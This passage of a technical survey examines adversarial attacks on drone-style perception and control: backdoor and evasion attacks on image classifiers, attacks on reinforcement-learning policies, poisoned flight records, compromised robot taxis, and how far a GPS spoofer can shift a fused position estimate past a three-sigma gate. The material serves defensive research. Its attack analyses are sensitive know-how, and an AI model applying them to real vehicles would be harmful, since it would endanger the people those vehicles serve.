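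*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a PGD attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, from 94.0% to almost zero. An adversarially trained network was 77.5% accurate under attack, but only 89.5% accurate on unaltered images.

Ordinary accuracy falls further as training allows larger changes to each pixel. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022), accuracy on the same photographs started at about 94.5%. It was 87% when training allowed each pixel's brightness to change by up to 4/255 of the full range, about 80% at 12/255 and about 70% at 16/255. Training against small shifts in pixels' positions instead of their brightness gave 84%.

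### Adding a second kind of alteration

Suppose the attacker may use any of $k$ kinds of alteration, with permitted ranges $B_1, \dots, B_k$. In 2019 Tramèr and Boneh proposed two replacements for the inner maximum:

$$\text{worst: } \max_{j}\ \max_{x'\in B_j(x)} \ell \qquad\qquad \text{average: } \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'\in B_j(x)} \ell$$

If the most harmful brightness change gives an error of 2.0 and the most harmful pixel shift gives 0.4, the first version trains only on the brightness change. The second trains on both to reduce their average error, 1.2. Each version needs a separate search for every kind of alteration. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) instead used a single search that tries one move of each kind at every step and keeps the one that increases the error most.

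Gao and colleagues trained models against pixel changes of up to 2/255 and small shifts together, and average accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. Most of this loss probably came from the shifts, since training against them alone gave 84%. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, average accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%. A drone with that accuracy would misread more than two in five images even when not under attack, so it would be of little use however well it resisted attacks.

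The worst-case and average formulas both assume that the attacker uses only one of several attacks on each image, because each altered image stays within one of the permitted ranges. An attacker who shifts the pixels and then changes their brightness can produce an image outside all of those ranges, which neither formula covers.

### A poisoned model and an altered input, designed together

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied an attacker who tampers with the model and later alters the images it receives. For the medicine drone, this might be a dishonest supplier of the landing-pad detector who can also put patterns on rooftops. The experiments themselves used digital images. The attacker's problem is

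$$\min_{x,\,\theta}\ \ell(x;\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_f(x) + \nu\,\ell_s(\theta)$$

The first term is small when the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The second measures how much the image has changed, and the third how much the model's answers to other images have changed. $\lambda$ and $\nu$ set how important it is to hide each change. The researchers optimised the image and the model in turn, each time using the latest version of the other, and compared the result with changing only the image or only the model. They used CIFAR10, photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, pictures of skin lesions and German traffic signs.

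The two changes reinforced each other. On the skin pictures, with each change limited to a fifth of what that attack would have needed alone, the classifier's confidence in the attacker's answer was about 0.25 when only the input was altered, about 0.4 when only the model was altered, and more than 0.8 when both were. That is higher than the sum of the two separate confidences, 0.65, and higher than the $1 - 0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.55$ expected if the effects were independent.

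The joint design accounts for part of the gain. TrojanNN, an older backdoor attack, optimises its trigger first and then retrains the model to respond to it. When Pang and colleagues optimised the trigger and model together, the success rate on traffic signs was 39 percentage points higher than TrojanNN's for a trigger of the same size and transparency. A test that combines two separately designed attacks could therefore considerably understate the danger.

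Geometry explains why a small change in each can replace a large change in one. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each answer. An evasion attack moves an image a distance $h$ across the boundary between two regions. A poisoning attack leaves the image in place and pushes the boundary out in a bulge of height $h$ until it covers the image. The bulge also changes the answers for other images it covers, which might expose the attack.

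If the image moves a fraction $z$ of the way to the boundary, the bulge needs a height of only $(1-z)h$. For a shallow bulge shaped like part of a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the volume shrinks by a factor of about

$$(1-z)^{(d+1)/2}$$

In two dimensions, moving the image 5% of the way cuts the volume by about 7%. In 50 dimensions, the same move cuts the volume by about 73%, and images have far more than 50 dimensions. This calculation assumes that the original boundary is flat and that other images are spread evenly inside the bulge, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

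On the traffic signs, the joint attack used 5% of the usual input change and removed more than 48% of the poisoning attack's side effects. But poisoning alone lowered accuracy on other signs by only 0.27 percentage points, a loss that few operators would have noticed. The reduction mattered more on the ImageNet photographs, where poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 3.83 points.

The attacker can also split the change between the input and the model so that neither looks suspicious. On CIFAR10, with 23% of the usual input change, two detectors of altered inputs caught 29% and 43% of the attacks, and a detector of tampered models caught 29%. Pang and colleagues then built a detector that checks for signs of both kinds of tampering, but it was only slightly better against their optimised backdoors.

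Adversarial training did not repair the poisoned models either. After the models were retrained on the skin pictures, ordinary evasion attacks succeeded less than 40% of the time, while the joint attack still succeeded nearly 80% of the time with a maximum alteration 30 times smaller. The researchers hadn't adapted the joint attack to this defence, so an attacker who did might have succeeded more often.

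### When protection against each attack fails against both

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, examined a combined attack that needs no backdoor. The attacker alters the training images by up to a small limit, $\varepsilon$, leaves their labels correct, and later alters the trained model's inputs by up to the same limit. Adversarial training with limit $\varepsilon$ generally protects against either attack alone, but it can fail when the two are combined.

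Their explanation uses a simple classifier that must decide whether $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature has an average value of $y$, and many weak features have an average of $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. Let $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and suppose the correct answer is $+1$:

1. On clean data, each weak feature averages 0.1. An evasion attack can push it to $-0.1$, so a model that relies on weak features gets the answer wrong.
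2. Adversarial training takes this into account. It finds that the weak features can be turned against the model, and learns to ignore them.
3. The poisoner raises each weak feature in the training data to 0.3. Even after the worst change of 0.2, it still averages 0.1, so the model concludes that the weak features are safe and uses them.
4. The real inputs still average 0.1, and the evasion attack pushes them to $-0.1$ as before.

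With at least 300 weak features and moderate noise, accuracy under attack falls below 1%. A model that used only the strong feature could keep more than 99% accuracy if the noise were slightly lower. The poison makes the training data easier to classify, but an operator checking for corrupted data would probably look for the opposite.

A larger training limit solves this problem. A clean image is at most $\varepsilon$ from its poisoned version and at most $\varepsilon$ from its altered version, so the two versions are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Training with a limit of $2\varepsilon$ is therefore enough for any attack of this type, and Tao and colleagues suggest that 1.5 to 1.75 times $\varepsilon$ is a good choice in practice. In the example, a limit of 0.3 is enough.

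The limits for the two attacks thus add up in the worst case, and so does some of the loss of accuracy. If an attacker can change pixels by 8/255, doubling the limit means training at 16/255, where Gao and colleagues measured only about 70% accuracy. Tao's analysis mostly assumes that the attacker can alter the whole training set, which is realistic if one organisation supplies all the data but pessimistic if the operator collects most of it.

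### The dispute over backdoors

According to Gao and colleagues, Weng and co-authors found in 2020 that training a model against small pixel changes strengthened its memory of a backdoor trigger, even though a trigger is also an alteration of the image. This meant a trade-off between resisting evasion and resisting backdoors. A plausible explanation is that the training makes the model rely less on faint details and more on strong ones, such as a high-contrast patch used as a trigger.

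Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, got a much more encouraging result on MNIST's handwritten digits. In 5% to 30% of the training set, they used images with a faint X in the corner and a false label. The backdoor succeeded every time after ordinary training, but after adversarial training it succeeded at most 5% of the time when the false label was 0, and at most 6% across all ten labels.

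The X changed no pixel by more than 0.3 of the full range, which was also the limit on changes in adversarial training. Adversarial training on the clean data requires the model to recognise a 7 under every change of up to 0.3, including the addition of the X, but the poisoned examples label a 7 with an X as a 0, so the model can't fit both. In every poisoned run, its error on the training set was two or three percentage points higher than the share of poisoned examples, as one would expect if it learned almost none of the false labels.

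Manoj and Blum proved that, with enough data and exact optimisation, this conflict means that either the trained model resists the backdoor or its training error is high enough to justify rejecting the data. The higher error would be hard to see with only 0.5% of the data poisoned.

They also measured evasion on the same poisoned models, which few of these studies did. The error on altered inputs was 8% to 9% without poison, at most 13% with up to 20% of the data poisoned, and 13% to 20% with 30% poisoned. Poisoning therefore also weakened the protection against evasion, though mostly at shares an outsider would find difficult to reach.

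Gao and colleagues then varied the trigger and the training limit. The table shows their CIFAR10 results beside the MNIST result, with brightness limits converted to a share of the full range.

| Study and trigger | Share of data poisoned | Alteration used in training | Backdoor success after training | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum: faint X on digits | 5–30% | Brightness, 0.3 | 0–6% | 94–98% |
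| Gao and colleagues: 3 by 3 checkerboard | 0.5% | Brightness, 0.047 | 100% | about 80% |
| Same checkerboard | 0.5% | Brightness, 0.063 | near 0% | about 70% |
| Same checkerboard | 0.5% | Small pixel shifts | 3% | 84% |
| Cartoon blended into the whole image | 5% | Brightness, 0.016 | 5% | 87% |

The checkerboard backdoor's success rate rose with the brightness limit up to 0.047 and fell at larger limits, so Weng's trade-off holds over only part of the range. The kind of alteration mattered just as much as the brightness limit. Pixel shifts nearly eliminated the checkerboard backdoor but left the blended cartoon with a success rate of about 80%.

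Differences in the trigger's size relative to the training limit explain most of the disagreement. The X on the digits was small enough to fall within the limit, so the training covered it. A checkerboard patch can change a pixel by far more than the 0.047 limit, so the model never learned to ignore it. The limit used on MNIST was also more than six times as large, which digits can tolerate because they are almost entirely black and white.

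This doesn't explain everything. Shift training doesn't cover the checkerboard trigger either, because slightly moving the pixels of a photograph can't produce a checkerboard. Gao and colleagues suggest that the shifts distort the patch during training, which stops the model from memorising a stable pattern. They found that, at about the same clean accuracy, the backdoor succeeded 45% of the time after training with random shifts, against 3% with shifts chosen to do the most harm. Neither explanation accounts for the sudden success of brightness training at 0.063.

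An operator doesn't know the trigger in advance, so can't choose training to suit it. The trigger might not come from poisoning at all. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found 315 backdoor-like weaknesses in 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet. In one case, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 94% of ImageNet's validation images to the same class. Cleaning the training data would not remove a weakness of this kind, because the data contained no poison.

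### One defence for both threats

Gao and colleagues combined brightness changes with pixel shifts to defend against backdoors whose trigger is unknown. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of all seven backdoors they tried to below 6%. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate was 5.5%, but one blended trigger still worked 22.9% of the time. The method needs no clean dataset, unlike some of the defences they compared it with. However, they measured only backdoor success and clean accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how well the combined training resists evasion.

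Their test against an adaptive attacker was also limited. They designed poison to survive brightness training at 8/255, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time. But the same method was not very strong against an undefended model either, succeeding 2% to 49% of the time depending on how much it could change the images. They attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation problem. The attack's failure is therefore weak evidence that a better one would fail. They also didn't test the method against the combined defence.

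Niu and colleagues instead used a connection between the two attacks. When they altered images to fool a clean model, the wrong answers were spread almost evenly across the classes. When they altered images to fool a model with a backdoor, more than 40% of the answers in one ten-class test were the class the backdoor was meant to produce. Inside the network, these altered images also resembled images with the trigger. A defender can therefore create approximate copies of the triggered images without knowing the trigger.

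Their method, Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), uses these copies to repair a model that has already been trained:

1. It alters images from a small extra dataset to fool the infected model, then retrains the model on them with the correct labels. This weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen class.
2. It retrains the model on the unaltered images to recover accuracy, and averages the models from successive rounds.
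3. It looks for poisoned images in the extra dataset, mainly by checking where the infected and repaired models disagree. It removes those images and trains the model to unlearn them.
4. It repeats the process. As the backdoor disappears, the first step becomes ordinary adversarial training.

On CIFAR10, PUD cut the success rates of five kinds of backdoor from at least 99% to between 0.3% and 1.4%, even though the extra dataset contained poisoned data. The next table gives the evasion results, with each cell showing accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under a PGD attack.

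| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | PUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 94.0% / 0.01% | 89.5% / 77.5% | 92.3% / 76.1% |
| Traffic signs | 99.4% / 11.8% | 92.2% / 70.8% | 98.5% / 68.5% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 98.7% / 3.6% | 94.3% / 79.2% | 94.5% / 79.9% |

On these figures, PUD protects against evasion about as well as adversarial training and reduces accuracy less, so the two kinds of protection seem to be compatible. But the main text doesn't give the size of the alterations, so the percentages are hard to compare with other work. In a separate test on a CIFAR10 model with a blended-image backdoor, PUD's accuracy under attack was 59.4%, about 17 points below the figure in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The lower figure may be the better guide for an operator who has to repair an infected model.

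Niu and colleagues cite Manoj and Blum for the claim that adversarial training cannot stop backdoors when the training data is poisoned, although it could in the digit experiments. Niu and colleagues' results don't depend on this claim, but it shows how easily people can generalise too far from a finding about one trigger and one limit.

The main experiments test backdoors and evasion separately, so the combined attack is mostly unexamined. Measuring evasion on a repaired model covers poisoning followed by an unrelated alteration, but not an attacker who designs the backdoor and the altered input together. The main experiments don't include that attack or a backdoor built to survive PUD. Such a backdoor is a real concern because PUD depends on the model tending to assign altered images to the attacker's chosen class, and an attacker who controls the training could try to prevent that.

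All these experiments used classifiers that are small by current standards, and none tested a controller that also reads language. Rose and Oprea's certificate covers poisoning and altered inputs together, but many of the triggers used here are too large for it. For larger changes, the missing experiment is probably one in which an attacker with full knowledge of a defence such as PUD optimises the poison and the input together.

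## Simulation studies of learned policies and planners under attack

One wrong action by a drone can lead to others, unlike an error by an image classifier, which treats each image separately. Tests on single images don't show how far the damage spreads, so researchers usually study this in simulators.

Most of the policies they test come from reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns which ones pay off. At each step the system is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The medicine drone's state might include its position, speed and battery charge, with a positive reward for a delivery and a negative one for a collision. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest value, which is the expected total

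$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

### A false state and a true one

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined a state-adversarial decision process, which separates the state that the policy observes from the real one. Each step works as follows:

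1. The system is in the true state $s$.
2. The attacker replaces it with a false state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, usually the states close to $s$.
3. The policy chooses an action for $\nu(s)$.
4. The system carries out that action in $s$, which determines the reward and the next true state.

If a drone is 3 metres from a wall and the attacker can shift its position reading by 2 metres, the policy may act as if the wall were 5 metres away, even though the drone will hit it after 3 metres. The definition covers spoofed sensors and altered camera images because it limits only the change in what the policy observes. It doesn't cover attacks on motors or training data.

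For a fixed policy, finding the worst attacker is a reinforcement-learning problem in which the attacker's actions are the false states and its reward is the negative of the system's. The defender's problem is harder because there is sometimes no policy that is best in every state, which Zhang and colleagues proved for policies that use only the current observation. In their example with three states, the attacker can make the normally best policy choose the wrong action every time and earn no reward. A policy that acts at random still earns some reward because false states don't affect it.

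### Why small errors grow

Suppose a false heading makes the drone drift 0.1 metres further from its route at every step, nothing corrects the drift, and the penalty for each step is the drone's distance from the route. The total penalty is $0.1 + 0.2 + \dots + 1.0 = 5.5$ after ten steps and 21 after twenty. Doubling the length of the attack almost quadruples the total penalty, because the drift from each step also adds to the penalty at every later step.

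The same effect appears in the 2020 paper's limit on the value that a policy can lose:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\; \max_{s}\,\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{TV}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\bigr)$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in one step, and $D_{TV}$ is the largest change in the probability of any group of actions when the policy observes $\hat{s}$ instead of $s$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit multiplies $D_{TV}$ by about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$, although no two policies can differ in value by more than $200\,R_{\max}$. The limit is therefore informative only if the attack changes the action probabilities by less than about one percentage point. Its main use is to suggest training a policy whose actions hardly change within $B(s)$.

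### Smoother policies and trained attackers

To pursue that goal, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to training. In simplified form, it is

$$\kappa \sum_{s}\,\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \lVert \pi(s) - \pi(\hat{s}) \rVert^2$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the average action in state $s$ and $\kappa$ sets how much smoothness matters compared with reward. This is regularization. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered an ordinary policy's score from 21 to −21, the best and worst possible results. The regularized policy still scored 21.

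Simply adding attacked observations to the training, as in adversarial training for classifiers, worked badly. A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper scored 3,168 after ordinary training but only 174 when half its training steps were under attack, even with no attack during the test. The attacks made learning unstable, so the robot never learned to hop well.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), from the same group, found a better way to train against an attacker. They trained an attacker against the current policy, then trained the policy against that attacker, and kept alternating. They also gave the policy a memory, because earlier observations can help reveal a false one. They illustrated the benefit of memory with a small grid in which the attacker can report a neighbouring square instead of the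 true one. A policy without memory repeatedly walked into a trap, even though it was a simple lookup table rather than a neural network. A policy with eight memory states did almost as well as if there had been no attack.

The table gives average rewards, first without an attack and then under the most harmful of six kinds of attack. The last column shows the results of combining the trained attacker, the memory and the regularization.

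| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | Regularized | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant (four legs) | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The negative rewards mean that the attacker made the robots run backwards. The combined method kept the most reward under attack on all four robots, but these scores overstate its robustness if the attacks were weak. The strongest attack from 2020 left the regularized Ant with a reward of 3,412, while the trained attacker reduced it to 2,511. A better attacker might lower the combined method's scores as well.

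### The price of preparing for the worst

Regularization cut the HalfCheetah policy's normal reward by about half. Against random noise within the same limit, the regularized policy earned 3,619 and the ordinary policy earned 5,486. The regularized policy did better only against stronger attacks.

If HalfCheetah faces the worst attack on a share $q$ of its missions and no attack on the rest, the average reward is $7{,}117 - 7{,}777q$ for the ordinary policy and $3{,}632 - 604q$ for the regularized one. Regularization therefore raises the average reward only if more than 49% of missions come under attack. For the combined method, the threshold is about 15%. An operator might still want the protection at a much lower attack rate if one failure could injure somebody, but would have to accept a lower reward on every mission without an attack.

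*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) proposes PROTECTED, a method that trains a small set of policies and then adapts its choice among them to the attacks the system meets during deployment. The aim is to do better against mild attacks while staying robust to the worst ones. Training builds the set by repeatedly searching for policies that are not dominated, meaning that any replacement would do worse against at least one attacker.

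With the ordinary and combined HalfCheetah policies in the set, a system that always chose correctly would earn a reward of 7,117 in calm conditions and 4,806 under the worst attack. In practice, the system has to learn from its results which policy suits the conditions, and trying the ordinary policy at the wrong moment earns −660. An adaptive attacker could also attack mildly until the system settles on the ordinary policy, then attack harder. The approach therefore suits a system that makes many short runs and can tolerate a bad one, but not a drone that could crash while trying the wrong policy, before it can switch.

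### Learning from falsified records

The medicine drone could learn from records of past flights instead of by trial and error. This is called offline reinforcement learning. Each record contains a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state, and an attacker who poisons the data can falsify any of the four.

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) falsified one element (the state, action, reward or next state) in 30% of the records for three simulated robots. In the random version, they added noise of up to one standard deviation to states, actions or next states, or replaced rewards with random numbers. In the adversarial version, they searched within the same range for the states, actions or next states with the lowest estimated value, or reversed the sign of the rewards.

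Most of the tested methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Training pushes this estimate towards a target, $r + \gamma V(s')$. If the recorded next state $s'$ is false, the target can be far off, and the error then spreads to the estimates for states that lead to $s$.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) limits the harm by imitating recorded actions. It gives each action a weight of

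$$e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

so it copies most closely the actions that turned out better than expected, and $\beta$ sets how strong this preference is. A false value can make IQL copy the wrong recorded action, but training never rewards it for an invented action that merely looks good to a faulty estimate. When Yang and colleagues took away the imitation and kept the rest of the method, performance fell almost to zero under corruption.

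Their improved version, Robust IQL, adds three things:

- It rescales every part of the state to a similar range, so that one instrument with large numbers doesn't dominate the training.
- It uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one. An error of 10 then counts 19 times as much as an error of 1 at the usual setting, instead of 100 times. One absurd target therefore has much less influence.
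- It trains up to five estimates of $Q$ and uses one of the lower ones. Estimates of 50, 52, 53, 54 and 56 agree well, and the second lowest is 52. A falsified record might produce 10, 40, 55, 70 and 90, which have the same average but a second lowest value of 40, so the policy copies that action less.

IQL normally uses the lower of two value estimates. When next states were false, this repeatedly lowered the values until they were hugely negative, so Robust IQL can use a less extreme estimate.

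The next table shows scores averaged over the three robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. EDAC is an older method that rates unfamiliar actions lower, and plain copying imitates every record equally.

| Falsified element | Plain copying, random | EDAC, random | IQL, random | Robust IQL, random | IQL, adversarial | Robust IQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
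| States | 21.5 | 1.0 | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Actions | 25.7 | 77.1 | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Rewards | 23.8 | 15.2 | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next states | 23.8 | 0.7 | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |

EDAC had the highest score of these four methods with random false actions but was nearly useless with false states, so a method's performance under one kind of corruption is weak evidence of its performance under another. Robust IQL improved most against false next states, mainly because of the Huber loss. It still performed worst with false states.

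Random false states did more damage to Robust IQL than adversarially chosen ones, so the adversarial changes were not the worst possible, and a stronger poisoner might do more harm. When Yang and colleagues doubled the permitted size of adversarial changes to actions, Robust IQL's score on Walker2d fell from 66.1 to 7.9.

They also falsified all four elements together, each in a separately chosen 10% or 20% of the records. At 20%, about 59% of records contained at least one false element. Robust IQL consistently outperformed the other methods, and removing any of its three parts made it worse. This is encouraging, but the changes were random and independent. A real poisoner could coordinate them, for example by matching a dangerous action with a false reward and a false record of a safe landing.

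The tuning also makes the results in the table somewhat better than an operator could expect. Yang and colleagues chose the settings separately for each robot and kind of corruption, but an operator wouldn't know the kind of corruption in advance. In the mixed tests, though, a single group of settings was best or nearly best.

### How the loss grows with the corrupted share

The theory behind IQL gives a limit on the value lost to corruption. Apart from ordinary errors in imitation, the loss is at most

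$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of records, $\zeta$ is the total amount of corruption, and $M$ is larger when the data poorly cover the situations that the policy will meet. If every altered record is equally corrupt, $\zeta/N$ is proportional to the share of altered records. Quadrupling that share doubles the limit.

This is an upper limit, so the real loss may grow more slowly. It is also very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the experiments, it is informative only if $M\zeta/N$ is below 0.0001, which is almost certainly far less corruption than the experiments used. The good scores are simulation results that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

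Some loss is unavoidable with any method. If 2% of the flight records show landings in a strong crosswind, a poisoner who can alter 2% of the records can replace every crosswind record, leaving no data on how those landings really went. The harm then depends on how often the drone meets a strong crosswind, so the small overall share of altered records can be misleading.

### Backdoors and attacks at both stages

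A policy can carry a backdoor, just as a classifier can. For example, poisoned flight records might teach a drone to descend whenever a certain pattern is in view. Yang and colleagues measured average reward in a clean simulator, which probably wouldn't reveal such a backdoor. The damage can also outlast the trigger, because a drone that descends for two seconds may be among power lines by the time the pattern is out of view.

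*COPA* (2022) introduced certificates for policies trained on poisoned records. Like deep partition aggregation, it trains policies on separate parts of the data. It then combines their choices in one of three ways. One certificate guarantees that the action in a given state stays the same. The other guarantees a minimum total reward for a whole run, which is harder to prove because one changed action leads to states that the original run never visited, so the proof has to cover every action the poison could cause. With two possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 possible runs.

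These certificates don't cover an attacker who also falsifies what the policy observes during the run. The experiments didn't test this combination either. Zhang's group attacked the observations during the test, but any false observations in training were part of the defence. Yang's group poisoned the records and then tested without an attack.

*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) comes closer to a combined attack. It considers a policy that learns from old records and then keeps learning during use, where both the old and the new records may be corrupted. But falsifying a stored record changes what the policy learns next, not what it observes at that moment. A full test would use poison and later false observations that were designed together. The two would probably reinforce each other, since Tao and colleagues' poison taught image classifiers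 to rely on features that an attacker could later reverse. Poisoned flight records might similarly teach a drone to rely on the one sensor that the attacker can spoof.

### Planning without the suspects

A planner that coordinates a team predicts what its robots will do, and a compromised robot can make those predictions wrong. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a simulated fleet of robot taxis in San Francisco. A server assigns taxis to passengers based on the taxis' reported positions. A compromised taxi reports that it is at a passenger's location, gets the job and never picks the passenger up. Ignoring extreme values, as drones do in some consensus methods, wouldn't help much because the false position is an ordinary place in the city.

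The planner uses rollout, which tries to improve on a simple assignment rule by looking ahead. The rule minimises total travel time and reassigns taxis as requests arrive. For one taxi at a time, the planner tries alternative actions and simulates the next $H$ minutes with many samples of future demand, using the simple rule for all later decisions. It keeps the action with the lowest average penalty for waiting passengers and cancelled requests. This works only if the taxis do roughly what the simulation predicts. If the planner relies on a compromised taxi, it may send honest taxis elsewhere, and rollout can do worse than the simple rule.

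The server estimates trust from two kinds of evidence:

- **Position.** Each taxi gets a score between 0 and 1 for how reliable its position seems, averaged over 67 minutes. Francos and colleagues based the distribution of scores on real spoofing data from aerial and ground robots. An average below 0.673 marks the taxi as an adversary.
- **Behaviour.** The server keeps a count of good and bad evidence for each taxi, and both counts start at 1. A pickup adds 0.25 to the good count. A request that expires adds 0.25 to the bad count of the last taxi assigned to it, and so does any failure to arrive when a pickup was due. The trust score is the good count divided by the total, and a score of 0.1 or less can mark the taxi as an adversary.

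Either kind of evidence is enough to permanently remove a taxi before the look-ahead begins. Taxis with unclear evidence stay in the plan. Trust therefore changes which taxis the planner includes, but not the planning method.

The simulation covered two days on a network of 1,026 intersections, with demand based on real taxi records. The 35 honest taxis could just keep up with demand. Adding one compromised taxi made the backlog and cancellations keep growing under the simple rule. The server easily detected large false displacements from position scores. Smaller ones were harder to detect and still disrupted the service, but the server eventually identified those taxis from their behaviour. Using both kinds of evidence gave the lowest cost and left the fewest compromised taxis in service.

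With a planner look-ahead of 10 minutes, cancellations sometimes kept growing even after the compromised taxis were removed, because the fleet couldn't clear the existing backlog. Service was stable with a look-ahead of 20 minutes. With 49 honest taxis, one compromised taxi and a look-ahead of 30 minutes, trust-aware rollout had lower costs, fewer waiting passengers and fewer cancellations than the simple rule with the same monitoring. Much of the benefit thus depended on spare capacity, which a fleet operator has to pay for.

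The behaviour score reacts slowly and can be gamed. A taxi that never picks anyone up needs at least 32 penalties before its score falls to 0.1, and a taxi that makes one pickup for every nine penalties never falls that far. Francos and colleagues tested only compromised taxis that refuse every job, and they list partly cooperative ones as future work.

A more basic problem with the position score is that, in the simulation, it depends on the distance between the reported position and the true one, which the simulator knows. A real server would need an independent source for the true position, and if that source used the same satellite signal, one spoofer could corrupt both. An outside spoofer could also give honest taxis false positions, and the server would then permanently remove those taxis. In a fleet with no spare capacity, the removals would achieve the attacker's goal, much as a forced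 abstention does.

### What a simulator leaves out

The limits on these attacks are convenient numbers that nobody derived from what a real spoofer can do. In the Ant experiments, the attacker could slightly change all 111 numbers in the robot's state at every step, which would require a real attacker to control many sensors precisely and simultaneously. But one counterfeit satellite signal can move a position reading much further than these experiments allow. The results could therefore overstate some dangers and understate others.

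The trained attackers also had an unusual amount of practice, because they could run the same policy repeatedly in the same simulator and learn from every failure. An attacker without a copy of the policy would have to practise on the real vehicle, where each attempt might raise an alarm. The policies had an advantage too, because they were tested in the same simulated physics they were trained in, whereas real motors wear out and real sensor readings arrive late.

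Most of the simulated robots had no separate position filter, alarm or learned recovery controller between the false reading and the motors. On a real vehicle, these parts might stop an attack before it did much damage or react in a way that made the damage worse, and testing the policy alone can't show which would happen.

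## Experiments with spoofed sensors and sensor fusion

Real drones and cars combine readings from several sensors before they act. In experiments on driving software, this fusion blocked most false positions most of the time, but it could fail badly when one of the unspoofed sensors became less accurate. These results partly support engineers' general expectation that fusion would stop spoofing because several correct readings would outweigh a false one.

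### How much a gate lets through

Suppose the medicine drone has two estimates of its position along a street. The satellite receiver's errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre. Odometry, which adds up the drone's own measured movements, has a standard deviation of 3 metres. The usual way to combine them is inverse-variance weighting, which gives sensor $i$ a weight of

$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

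where $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation. The satellite position gets a weight of 0.9 and the odometry 0.1. If the errors are independent, no other weights give a smaller typical error. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.95 metres, slightly better than the satellite position alone.

Before combining the readings, the filter checks that they roughly agree. Unspoofed readings differ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+3^2} = 3.16$ metres. A three-sigma gate rejects any difference above three standard deviations, or 9.5 metres, which occurs in only about 1 in 370 unspoofed pairs. Ignoring noise, a spoofer can therefore add up to 9.5 metres to the satellite position without being rejected, which moves the estimate by up to $0.9 \times 9.5 = 8.5$ metres. The same false offset in the odometry would move it by only 0.95 metres. An attacker gains most by spoofing the most accurate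 sensor because fusion gives it the most weight.

Now suppose a second attack disturbs the odometry, perhaps with light projected under the drone's downward-facing camera, and raises its standard deviation to 6 metres. If the filter takes this into account, the satellite position's weight rises to 0.97 and the gate widens to 18.2 metres. The spoofer can then move the estimate by 17.8 metres, twice as far as before the second attack. With an unspoofed satellite signal, the second attack would hardly have mattered, because it would have raised the combined standard deviation only from 0.95 to 0.99 metres.

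In general, the largest shift that a three-sigma gate allows is

$$\frac{3\,\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{attacked}}^2+\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{rest}}$ is the combined standard deviation of all the other sensors.

Ignoring the odometry's new error would keep the gate at 9.5 metres, but about 12% of unspoofed pairs would then fail the check. Tightening the gate to 1.96 standard deviations reduces the spoofer's largest shift in the original example from 8.5 to 5.6 metres, but the filter then rejects 5% of unspoofed pairs.

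### A false satellite signal against Apollo's filter

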